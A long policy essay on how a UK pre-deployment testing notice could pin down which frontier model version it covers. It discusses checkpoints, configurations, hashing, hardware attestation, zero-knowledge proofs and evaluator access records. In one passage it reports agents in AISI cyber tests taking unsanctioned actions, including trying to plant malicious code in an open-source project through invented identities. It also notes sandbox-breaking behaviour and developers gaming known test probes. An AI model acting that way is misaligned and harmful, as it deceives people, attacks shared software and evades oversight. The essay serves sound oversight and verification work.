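# Specifying which model version a UK pre-deployment access notice covers

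## The UK's voluntary testing and how a frontier model changes before and after release

A pre-deployment access notice would be a statutory demand from a UK public body that an AI developer let it test a frontier model before release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. No such power exists in UK law. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, reported in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block a release whose risks they consider unacceptable. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does test frontier models, but it has no statutory power, and developers deal with it voluntarily.

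A notice would have to specify which model version it covers. Product names such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Mythos 5 do this badly, because each refers to a series of files and settings that the developer changes for months before launch and may keep changing afterwards. If a notice gives only the name, the developer chooses which version the testers get, and that version may be weaker than the one the public later uses or one the developer's own staff are already using.

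The government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute would run evaluations and do research, but would not act as a regulator, designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. Ministers expected its tests to work as an early warning system, which requires early access to models that the institute often lacked at first. In May 2024, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that, according to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the institute had failed to obtain some developers' models for testing before deployment.

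Access improved after that. AISI has published pre-deployment evaluations, from the end of 2024, of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November 2025 it reported on alignment tests (tests of whether a model acts as its developer and users intend) of "a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5", another Anthropic model. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that a user can call under its own identifier, often a date. A pre-release snapshot may differ from the version customers later get, depending on what the developer does to the model in between.

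### From the first training run to the updates after launch

A model is a set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. During the first large training run, the developer adjusts the weights over weeks or months using a large amount of text and other data. Engineers save copies along the way, partly so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the whole run. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. Later checkpoints are usually more capable, so an evaluator who receives one from midway through the run measures a weaker model than the final one. All the checkpoints and variants that descend from one such run make up a lineage. At this stage the lineage may have only an internal code name, so a notice that lists public product names would not cover it.

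The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or has it attempt tasks and rewards the good attempts (reinforcement learning). Much of a model's skill at long practical tasks, such as writing software, comes from post-training, as does its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Two teams that start from the same checkpoint but train it differently can end up with models that differ in both skill and manner. Evaluators often want a helpful-only variant, which has not been trained to refuse, because refusals hide what the model could do for someone who gets around them. From this stage on, the tested version can do more or less than the released one. A helpful-only variant will do things that the public model refuses to do, while an early post-trained checkpoint may lack skills that later rounds add.

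A developer's staff and automated systems can start using a model internally well before launch. Lynch and Corbett, in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, quote a letter in which AISI told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models". The strongest checkpoint in a lineage could be one that does this work and is never released. A notice that takes effect only when a developer plans a release would not cover it.

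The developer settles on a release candidate, the checkpoint it intends to launch unless testing reveals a problem. If outside testers find a problem and the developer fixes it, the version that ships is no longer the one they tested. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, recalls Anthropic's September 2025 account of its work with government researchers. The researchers received systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and early safeguards, and their findings led the company to alter its defences. Voluntary testing worked well in this case, but a repair has no outside check unless someone outside the company tests the model again afterwards.

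Customers rarely use a model's weights alone. They use them through a system layer, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers, tools such as web search, routing that sends some requests to a different model, and a computing budget. One set of weights together with one system layer is a configuration. The system layer considerably affects test results. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the computing budget of an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps) changes its measured capability. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) concluded that a statutory duty would have to define whether it covers only the base model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access.

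A developer can change a model after release. If the public name is an alias, the developer can redirect it to a different snapshot while customers keep using the same name. The developer can also loosen a classifier or rewrite the system prompt without changing the weights. It can even retrain the weights and keep the name, as Anthropic did with the "upgraded" Claude 3.5 Sonnet that AISI tested in 2024.

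A content hash, a short code computed from a file, can identify an exact set of weights, because altering any part of the file alters the code. But it does not reliably show whether a system's behaviour has changed. Developers often store weights at lower numerical precision to cut running costs, and the compressed copy gets a new hash even if it behaves much as before. Switching off a safety classifier leaves the hash of the weights unchanged. People disagree about when two versions are "the same model", but regardless, a notice needs a practical test of material change, meaning a change large enough, under whatever rule the law adopts, to require new testing or disclosure.

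### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

Two releases by Anthropic in 2026 show that access to one version does little to secure access to the next. Claude Mythos 5 came out alongside Claude Fable 5 in June. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both before release, according to proceedings reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four days earlier, on 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary had directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank.

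AISI was nevertheless running Mythos 5 again at the end of July, and the results were alarming enough to make the next version worth examining. eWeek reported that AISI carried out 122 cyber test runs between 25 and 28 July and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to win over a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. It was therefore testing a released model's weights in a configuration that no ordinary customer had.

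Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* quotes him as writing that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" at its release. He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The two American developers made these different choices within a few days of each other, and AISI had no legal means of securing the same access to both models.

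Ticong reports that Anthropic's own assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. The improvement may well be real, but it concerns the kind of conduct that AISI had caught in July, and AISI had no chance to check it before launch.

De Zoete also wrote in his letter that AISI's relationships let it test models "that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This suggests that AISI chooses models based on capability, which is sensible for a body with limited staff. But this approach could miss point releases such as 5.1, because a change in safeguards or temperament can matter without a jump in capability.

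Fable 5.1, the generally available product, shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do work that Fable blocks. If a UK notice had existed for models offered in the UK, and had identified them by product name, it would have missed Mythos 5.1, which was open only to selected US organisations. A notice covering every configuration of the weights behind any product on sale in the UK would have included Mythos 5.1, because Fable 5.1 uses the same weights. Even so, Anthropic might not have been able to comply lawfully, given what the US government was asking of it that month.

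### The White House request and the return of access

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and quotes a senior US official who called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The two companies had released several models two days earlier, including Claude Opus 5.5. The evidence for the request is second-hand but fairly good. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* carries a Bloomberg report in which a British official confirmed it. It is less clear whether the same request explains the absence of Mythos 5.1 three weeks before, as Anthropic gave no reason at the time.

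The interruption, whatever its extent, was short. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's new frontier model. Infosecurity Magazine took this to mean that the Trump administration had previously shut out every tester outside the US, but the Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The Indian Express also notes that the announcement did not name all the models under evaluation, so it does not show whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or the September releases by then.

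Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", and he did not claim that the problem had gone away.

### The case for voluntary testing

Narayan had already set out the government's reasoning on 8 July, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He argued that the aim is for the UK to be able to assess models before deployment, and that legislation is one possible means to that end. He knew of no country, at least outside the US, that gets pre-deployment access through a statute. He said the UK, which has no such statute, was the only country other than the US to test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He attributed this access to the UK having built an institute whose expertise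 the companies value, although none of them trains its models in Britain. He argued that anyone who wants to replace that mechanism should show that the new one would do better, but he did not rule out a statutory footing at some point.

I think this argument is stronger than its critics tend to allow. AISI's access depends on developers' goodwill, and a developer facing a legal demand from a country with a mid-sized market may hand over the minimum or launch there later. A UK notice also would not cancel a US export directive.

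But the results this argument relies on got worse within two months, and they were already in dispute in July. Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, told Narayan that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its work on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had yielded only interim results from a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, pointed to the safety documents that the developers publish with them, and offered the committee further detail. His reply addressed whether AISI had tested the models, but the exchange did not resolve Maynard's narrower complaint that the testers had been unable to check the version of GPT-5.5 that shipped.

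The government has generally preferred to regulate AI at the point of use. A minister said this in July 2025 when asked about statutory powers for the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that rules applying mainly at deployment place responsibility on users rather than designers.

### Proposals for compulsion, and what the government has offered

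Calls for a power to compel access came from several sources in 2026. On 13 July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and step in when harms appear. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute complained that AISI can find a risk but has no connection to anyone with the authority to act on it. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI Bill and a single statutory regulator. A private member's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill also came before Parliament.

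The government's own bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is a different kind of law. It was in the House of Lords in October, when Narayan promised amendments on loss of control and on the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", and that even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services.

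The Bill had not become law at the start of December. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, issued after Burnham's evidence to senior MPs on 30 November, promised that the government would pass it, with an amendment committing ministers to review whether it should cover government services. As Downing Street describes it, the Bill tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. None of those measures would give testers access to an unreleased model. Burnham also called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risk. He offered companies AISI's help with evaluation, which they remain free to decline.

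*Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contains the proposal that bears most directly on versions. According to the summary by SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The ten weaknesses it lists include the lack of statutory powers to access models and weak controls on training, testing and internal deployment. The committee would keep AISI as the source of technical evidence and create a separate regulator able to require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. Safeguards would apply during development as well as after launch, so they could cover checkpoints and internal use.

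The committee also recommends that material changes in a system's "capabilities, safeguards or use" should trigger reassessment. This is a better starting point than a version number. Further post-training can alter capabilities, loosening a classifier changes safeguards, and releasing a model to the general public after limiting it to vetted researchers changes its use, even if its weights stay the same. I am less sure whether Mythos 5.1 would trigger reassessment. On Anthropic's figures, the main change was that it took severely harmful actions less often than its predecessor. That is a change in what the model tends to do, rather than in what it can do or what restrictions are placed on it. The term "safeguards" could be stretched to include training of that sort. If a statute did not include it, a developer could completely retrain a model's conduct, for better or worse, without having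 to submit it for a second test.

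## Theory: what makes two versions the same model

A rule that requires a new test after a material change needs a fixed starting point, which is the system the testers examined. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, treat the identity of that system as a separate problem from its safety. They start from ordinary software, where the publisher does not alter a version after releasing it. When a security bulletin warns of a flaw in version 1.4.2 of a program, users can therefore check whether they have that version. Outsiders have no file to check for a hosted AI model, only a name, and the developer can change the configuration while keeping the name the same.

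### Stable references and bound claims

The paper's definitions are short. Let I be a set of identifiers, such as product names, version numbers or hashes, and let S be the set of system configurations that matter for some class of safety claims. A resolution is a function

r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

which takes each identifier either to one configuration or to ⊥, meaning that the identifier leads nowhere. A hosted service may give different users different things, so Ristea and Mavroudis also write r(i; c) for the configuration that identifier i reaches in circumstances c: a particular time, region, account or type of request. A context C is a collection of such circumstances. The reference is stable, written stable(r, i, C), if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C.

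Whether a name is stable therefore depends on the length of time and the number of users considered. A name can refer to the same model for an afternoon but not for a year, or for one customer but not across a country. Git, a system for tracking changes to code, has both stable and unstable references. A branch name is designed to move to newer code, while a commit hash always refers to the same code.

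A safety claim about the system called i, for use in context C, is bound if

stable(r, i, C) and r(i) ≠ ⊥.

In words, the claim is bound if a later party anywhere in the context can use the identifier to recover the configuration that the testers examined. The second condition is needed because an identifier that never resolves to any configuration still counts as stable. If a developer retires a model and its identifier then returns only errors, nobody can query the tested system again, and findings about it become unbound.

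An unbound claim may still be true. Suppose that AISI tests a model through its own account on 1 June and finds that it refuses to write malware. The developer launches the model in July and loosens a classifier in September. AISI's finding remains correct for the configuration it tested. But to say "this model refuses to write malware" is to claim both that the tested configuration refused and that customers who use the name reach that configuration. AISI can establish the first by testing, but it needs the developer's word or some technical check to establish the second. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that if neither is available, a regulator has to either retest on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every use of the service as possibly a use of an untested system.

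None of this requires bad faith. The paper takes routine maintenance as its baseline case, and also lists trials of new settings on some users and separate versions for different jurisdictions as ordinary causes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within four days, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout. Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with, because a developer that knows which questions the testers ask could change the system while keeping its answers to those questions the same.

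The definitions leave a gap that matters to anyone drafting a notice. Stability requires the same configuration throughout the context, but a reference counts as unstable only if it reaches "materially different" configurations. A change of server hardware that slightly alters the wording of answers could therefore leave a reference neither stable nor unstable. Ristea and Mavroudis narrow the gap by counting as part of a configuration only what may materially affect the behaviour under test, but they don't say how large the effect must be, so a statute would have to set that threshold. Their approach does at least tie the threshold to the claim, because S contains only the configurations relevant to a given class of claims, so a new biology classifier could unbind a finding about biological weapons and leave a finding about hacking intact.

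### Four tests of sameness

Two versions might count as the same model because their files are identical, they share a lineage, they behave alike or they have the same product name. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 show how widely the results of these tests can differ. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with them, describes them more exactly as two configurations with identical weights.

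A tester who compared only the weights would count Fable 5.1, which is public, and Mythos 5.1, which goes to vetted users, as the same model, and would miss how differently they perform on hacking tasks. A probe reads Fable 5.1's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a classifier. On most interfaces, flagged requests then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently across the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on these tasks and did not report separate results. Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against a stripped-down Firefox 147, while Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, produced 131.

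**Similar behaviour.** This test correctly separates Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, but someone who ran only cyber tests on Fable 5.1 could mistake it for the older Opus 4.8. A user who got past the classifier would still reach the stronger weights. The result also depends on what the tester measures. In another of Anthropic's tests, models searched open-source software for flaws and tried to exploit them. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 found flaws at similar rates (78.7%, 80.0% and 79.4% of trials), but they earned the top grade, for taking control of the program's execution, 17, 13 and 4 times respectively. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that adversarial testing cannot verify that the served model is the expected checkpoint. Behavioural fingerprinting, which compares answers to chosen probes over time, can detect many changes but cannot prove that the model is the same if the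 developer has learned the probes.

**Shared lineage**

A model's lineage includes versions that no customer would regard as interchangeable. Anthropic took snapshots at various points in training and also had a helpful-only version without safeguards. Its outside evaluators may receive a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. Treating a helpful-only version and the released model as the same would be a false match. Lineage is more useful for deciding which versions a notice should cover, because it can include a checkpoint that has no public name. However, outsiders would need the developer's training records to establish lineage. A developer could also use distillation, which trains a new model on an old one's answers, to pass on many of the old model's skills without any of its weights.

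**Same product name.** This test wrongly counts Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as different models, although they have the same weights. It can also wrongly count two versions as the same model. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it gave cyber defenders a version without the cyber safeguards. It planned to give selected biology researchers a version that kept the cyber safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones. Both versions were called Mythos 5, so a report that "Mythos 5" had refused to write an exploit would mean little unless it also stated which version the tester used.

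The 5.1 system card is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having no safeguards, and in another as relaxing certain safeguards for vetted users. The company ran its cyber tests with safeguards off and says this reflects what users with cyber access get. That may be true, but life-sciences users could get something different under the same name.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's next releases, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share an underlying model. Both came out in November. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Blocked cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, so the responses customers receive depend on three sets of weights as well as the classifiers. AISI was among the organisations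 that tested "the underlying model" before release. That phrase identifies the weights fairly well, but it doesn't make clear whether outsiders also tested Fable's safeguards.

Model IDs, the strings that programmers use to call a model, are more precise than product names. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that an ID such as claude-opus-5 refers to one fixed snapshot, and that it will not update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID. It also accepts aliases for some earlier models. The same page says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the ID stays the same. Anthropic's use of "configuration" is therefore evidently narrower than Ristea and Mavroudis's definition, which includes all three. A notice that used the word without defining it could leave out the safeguards.

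Even for the weights, a customer has only Anthropic's word. The company has good commercial reasons to keep its word, since customers build products on these IDs. But Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish references that stay stable because someone promises to maintain them from references that are stable by construction, and a content hash is of the second kind.

### How a content hash commits a developer to a file

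A developer can use a hash to commit to a set of weights without giving AISI a copy. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The developer freezes the weights file that it is submitting for testing.
2. It runs the file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters.
3. It signs and dates the code and sends it to AISI, but keeps the file.
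4. AISI tests the model through the developer's servers and records the code with its results.
5. After launch, an inspector runs the same function on the weights file in the developer's live service. If the new code matches the old one, the file has not changed.

This works because no one knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the code, or to make a second file that yields the same code. AISI therefore learns nothing useful about the weights, and the developer cannot substitute another file without changing the code. An outsider could still identify a short text, such as a system prompt, by guessing likely versions and hashing each one. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it and revealing the string only to the inspector.

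Large models usually come in many files. The developer can hash each file, then keep hashing the resulting codes in pairs until a single code covers everything. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer later reveal one file and prove that it belonged to the original set without revealing the others.

Step 4 is the weak point in the procedure because the hash commits the developer to a file but does not show that this file produced the answers AISI received. A developer could commit to one model and run a weaker one during the tests. An inspector with server access could check whether the files match, but only at the time of the inspection.

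A hash of the weights also cannot distinguish Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1. To commit to Fable 5.1 as the public uses it, Anthropic would also have to hash the probe, the classifier, the system prompt, the routing rules and the weights of Opus 4.8, which answers flagged requests. Some of these change often, and each change would produce a mismatch that someone would have to assess.

Converting a file can also produce a mismatch, even when the conversion loses no precision. For example, a weight of 1.5 is stored as 3FC0 in hexadecimal in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for AI models, and as 3FC00000 in the standard 32-bit format. The number is the same, but the file's bytes are different, so its hash is too. Reordering the file's contents or rewriting its header also changes the hash.

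Software engineers have a partial answer to this in reproducible builds, which always turn the same source into an identical output. A developer could likewise give an inspector the conversion program and both hashes. The inspector would run the program on the original file, on the developer's premises, and check that the result had the second hash. This would prove that the converted file came from the original. If the conversion also reduced numerical precision, someone would still have to test whether the model's behaviour had changed.

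### Hardware attestation

Attestation addresses the weakness in step 4 by having the processor sign a statement of what it loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the hardware encrypts and isolates even from the machine's operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the mechanism. The environment keeps a measurement, typically a chain of hashes of the code and data loaded into it. The processor signs a report containing the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the measurement with the expected one.

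In Ristea and Mavroudis's version, the developer commits to the weights and serving configuration when the environment starts up, and the environment signs each answer with a key linked to the report. Without seeing the weights, AISI could record the measurement during its tests and check after launch whether answers from the public service came with the same measurement.

The tests could also run inside the protected environment. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a protocol in which auditors and developers load the model, the audit code and the test data into this environment, run the benchmarks, and publish signed results in a public registry. Users can later use the registry to check that they are dealing with the audited model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that the regulator cannot read the model and the hardware's operator cannot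 read the tests. Keeping the tests secret would matter to AISI because a developer that saw the questions could train a model to do well on them.

This requires trust in the chip manufacturer, which designs the isolation and vouches for the keys. It also requires trust that the developer set up the environment honestly, although the developer could not alter signed answers afterwards without detection. Ristea and Mavroudis accept that the method fails if the developer controls the whole attestation system. This could be a practical problem for Google, which designs the chips it runs Gemini on. A UK body would then need independent assurance about the chips. It would also need an up-to-date record of which measurement belongs to the tested system, since a valid signature on an unknown measurement shows only that some software ran.

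Ristea and Mavroudis claim that any change to the served configuration would produce a different report, but that holds only if the whole configuration is inside the measured environment. If Fable's classifier and router ran on ordinary servers outside it, Anthropic could change them without affecting the report on the weights. If they ran inside it, every routine update to them would change the report. In Ristea and Mavroudis's data, a field in OpenAI's interface that supposedly identifies the serving setup took dozens of values even for dated snapshots, which suggests that the report could change often. Attestation would reliably reveal that something had changed, but AISI would then have to find out whether the change mattered.

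The difficulty is mostly one of engineering. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions of the basic technology, but a frontier model runs across many graphics processors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that a trusted report from a single chip might therefore give auditors too little information. *Trusting What You Cannot See* presents AFTUNE, a system that applies attestation to fine-tuning as well as to ordinary use, and identifies the size of the computations as a new difficulty. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the key-management infrastructure that commercial AI services would need did not exist as of May 2026. They still consider attestation the best option for regulation, because regulated developers have a reason to cooperate. That seems right as a direction for the next few years, but developers may not be able to supply full attestation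 if a notice required it now.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show, without revealing secret data, that a computation on that data gave a stated result. For a language model, the developer might prove that the weights behind a given commitment produce a given answer to a given prompt. The verifier does not have to trust the developer or the maker of the developer's chips.

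*NanoZK* (2026) describes one way to do this. The developer commits to the weights. When a request arrives, the developer runs the model, hashes the intermediate result after each layer, and produces a separate proof for each layer that the committed weights turn one intermediate result into the next. The verifier first checks that the commitment belongs to the announced model, then checks the proofs, and accepts the answer only if every check passes. The layer proofs are independent, so many machines can work on them at once.

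The verifier still relies on the proof system's security assumptions and on whoever translated the model into mathematical form. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) stresses that a proof certifies only a precisely specified computation. If the specification leaves out the safety classifier, the proof does not cover it. AISI would also need to obtain the commitment when it ran its own tests. Otherwise the proof would show that the developer used a fixed set of weights, but not that AISI had tested them.

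Verifying the proofs takes little time or compute, but generating them is slow. The times below come from *DiFR* (2025), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (2026). Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.

| Proof system | Model size | Time to produce the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler by Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) | *DiFR* |
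| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass through the model, plus 986 for the commitment | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds, with 2.4 seconds to verify | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a 512-token text, including the commitment | *zkLLMPoT* |

*DiFR* cites an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days of proving and 23 days of commitment for a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model. This is probably too pessimistic, because a developer should need to commit to its weights only once if they do not change, and it could in principle prove a finished answer in one pass instead of token by token. More recent figures are more encouraging. In *zkLLMPoT*, a model 104 times larger took only 8.3 times as long. However, the rows of the table do not form a clean trend because the systems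 prove somewhat different things. Frontier developers rarely disclose the size of their models, but these are almost certainly far larger than 13 billion parameters, and none of the timings covers a system layer like Fable's.

Some checks need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one in which the developer commits to a record of the whole computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a path of connected neurons through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it includes the weights along the path, so each check reveals a small part of the model.

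AISI could check a public service by choosing a few past answers at random and demanding proofs for only those, as long as the developer had committed to its records beforehand. Because the developer could not predict which answers AISI would choose, it would risk detection whenever it used other weights. Each check might take minutes for a model of 13 billion parameters. No one has shown that such checks would be practical for a model the size of Mythos 5.1. Until someone does, AISI would have to rely on hashes and inspections, with attestation where the developer's hardware supports it.

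## Published test records: which checkpoints outside evaluators received

Published records of outside testing identify model versions much less precisely than a hash would. A developer's system card, published at launch, typically describes what an evaluator received in a short phrase, such as "an earlier checkpoint". Some evaluators also publish their own reports, which can confirm or add to the developer's account.

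*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (miclchen), lists what developers and evaluators have disclosed about the length of this access. Chen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6, made spot checks and corrections, and advises checking the original sources for verified information. His entry for GPT-4.5 matches OpenAI's (2025) system card. The rows below that cite only Chen are provisional, because an AI model can misquote or misdate a document.

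Two other rows are based on first-hand accounts. One account, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* from NIST, the US standards agency, summarizes joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, which was part of NIST. The other is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio works on biological risks. A dash means the information is not in the source, although the developer may have disclosed it elsewhere.

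| Evaluator | Version received | Length of access | Version released | What the developer said about the difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes | A version of o1 with tool-use and formatting faults | "A limited period" | o1, 5 December 2024 | Base model unchanged, later training incremental | NIST; OpenAI's o1 system card |
| METR | An earlier checkpoint | 7 days | GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | Scores in production "may vary slightly" | OpenAI |
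| Apollo Research | An early snapshot | — | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Snapshot obeyed harmful instructions too readily; later training largely fixed this | Anthropic |
| METR | First checkpoint on 10 July | 3 weeks of evaluation | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | — | Chen |
| AISI | An early snapshot on 22 September | Less than a week | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | — | Chen |
| METR | First checkpoint on 4 November | 2 weeks | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | — | Chen |
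| AISI | A pre-release snapshot | 8 days from 13 November | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | — | Chen; AISI |
| AISI | — | 3 working days | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | — | Chen |
| Apollo Research | Two checkpoints, on 24 and 26 January | — | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | — | Chen |
| SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days, 2 to 9 April | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | — | Chen |
| AISI | — | A compressed window | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | — | Evidence to the Business and Trade Committee |
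| AISI | None before launch | None | Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | — | De Zoete's letter |
| AISI | — | — | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | — | De Zoete's letter |
| AISI and others | "The underlying model" | — | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | — | Help Net Security |

### Short windows and early checkpoints

An early checkpoint gives evaluators more time but is less like the model customers will use. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and similar enough to the planned release. It called the precise definition of similarity an open scientific question.

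AISI also said that it could run automated tests in a few days at that time, but that quality checks and reporting extended the whole process to one or two weeks. Tests that needed manual work took one to two weeks, and full red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, could take several weeks. By those figures, three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 allowed little more than a round of automated tests. AISI prepares its experiments and draft reports before it receives a model, and it may have become faster since then. Even so, every evaluation period stated in the table is shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most systemic risks.

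Testing may also start after the date of access or end before launch. AISI received its snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 seven days before release, but a paper by Stein and colleagues, cited by Chen, says AISI and Apollo had less than a week. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

In one week, METR ran quick experiments on GPT-4.5 using agent software it had tuned for o1. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. OpenAI shared some of its internal results and helped METR interpret them. METR's own results seemed consistent with OpenAI's, which put GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1.

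METR says it received the checkpoint a week before release, which matches OpenAI's account. OpenAI also ran a final set of automated tests on the launched model. Such tests can link an outside evaluation to the released version if the developer also runs them on the evaluator's checkpoint and discloses both sets of scores. Without that comparison, METR's results apply only to the earlier checkpoint.

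Anthropic tested several safety-trained snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, several helpful-only versions and the final release candidate. Apollo received one checkpoint twelve days before launch and a second two days after that. According to Chen, who quotes the system card, Apollo expected that the experiments it wanted to run would take a significant amount of time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. This access would comply with a notice that required only "access before release", although it led to no formal finding about the model.

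### The argument that o1's earlier results still applied

OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint of o1 and released a later version on 5 December 2024. In the system card, OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied because the base model, the product of the first large training run, had not changed and the later training was incremental. Developers could still use this argument whenever they keep training a model after testing it.

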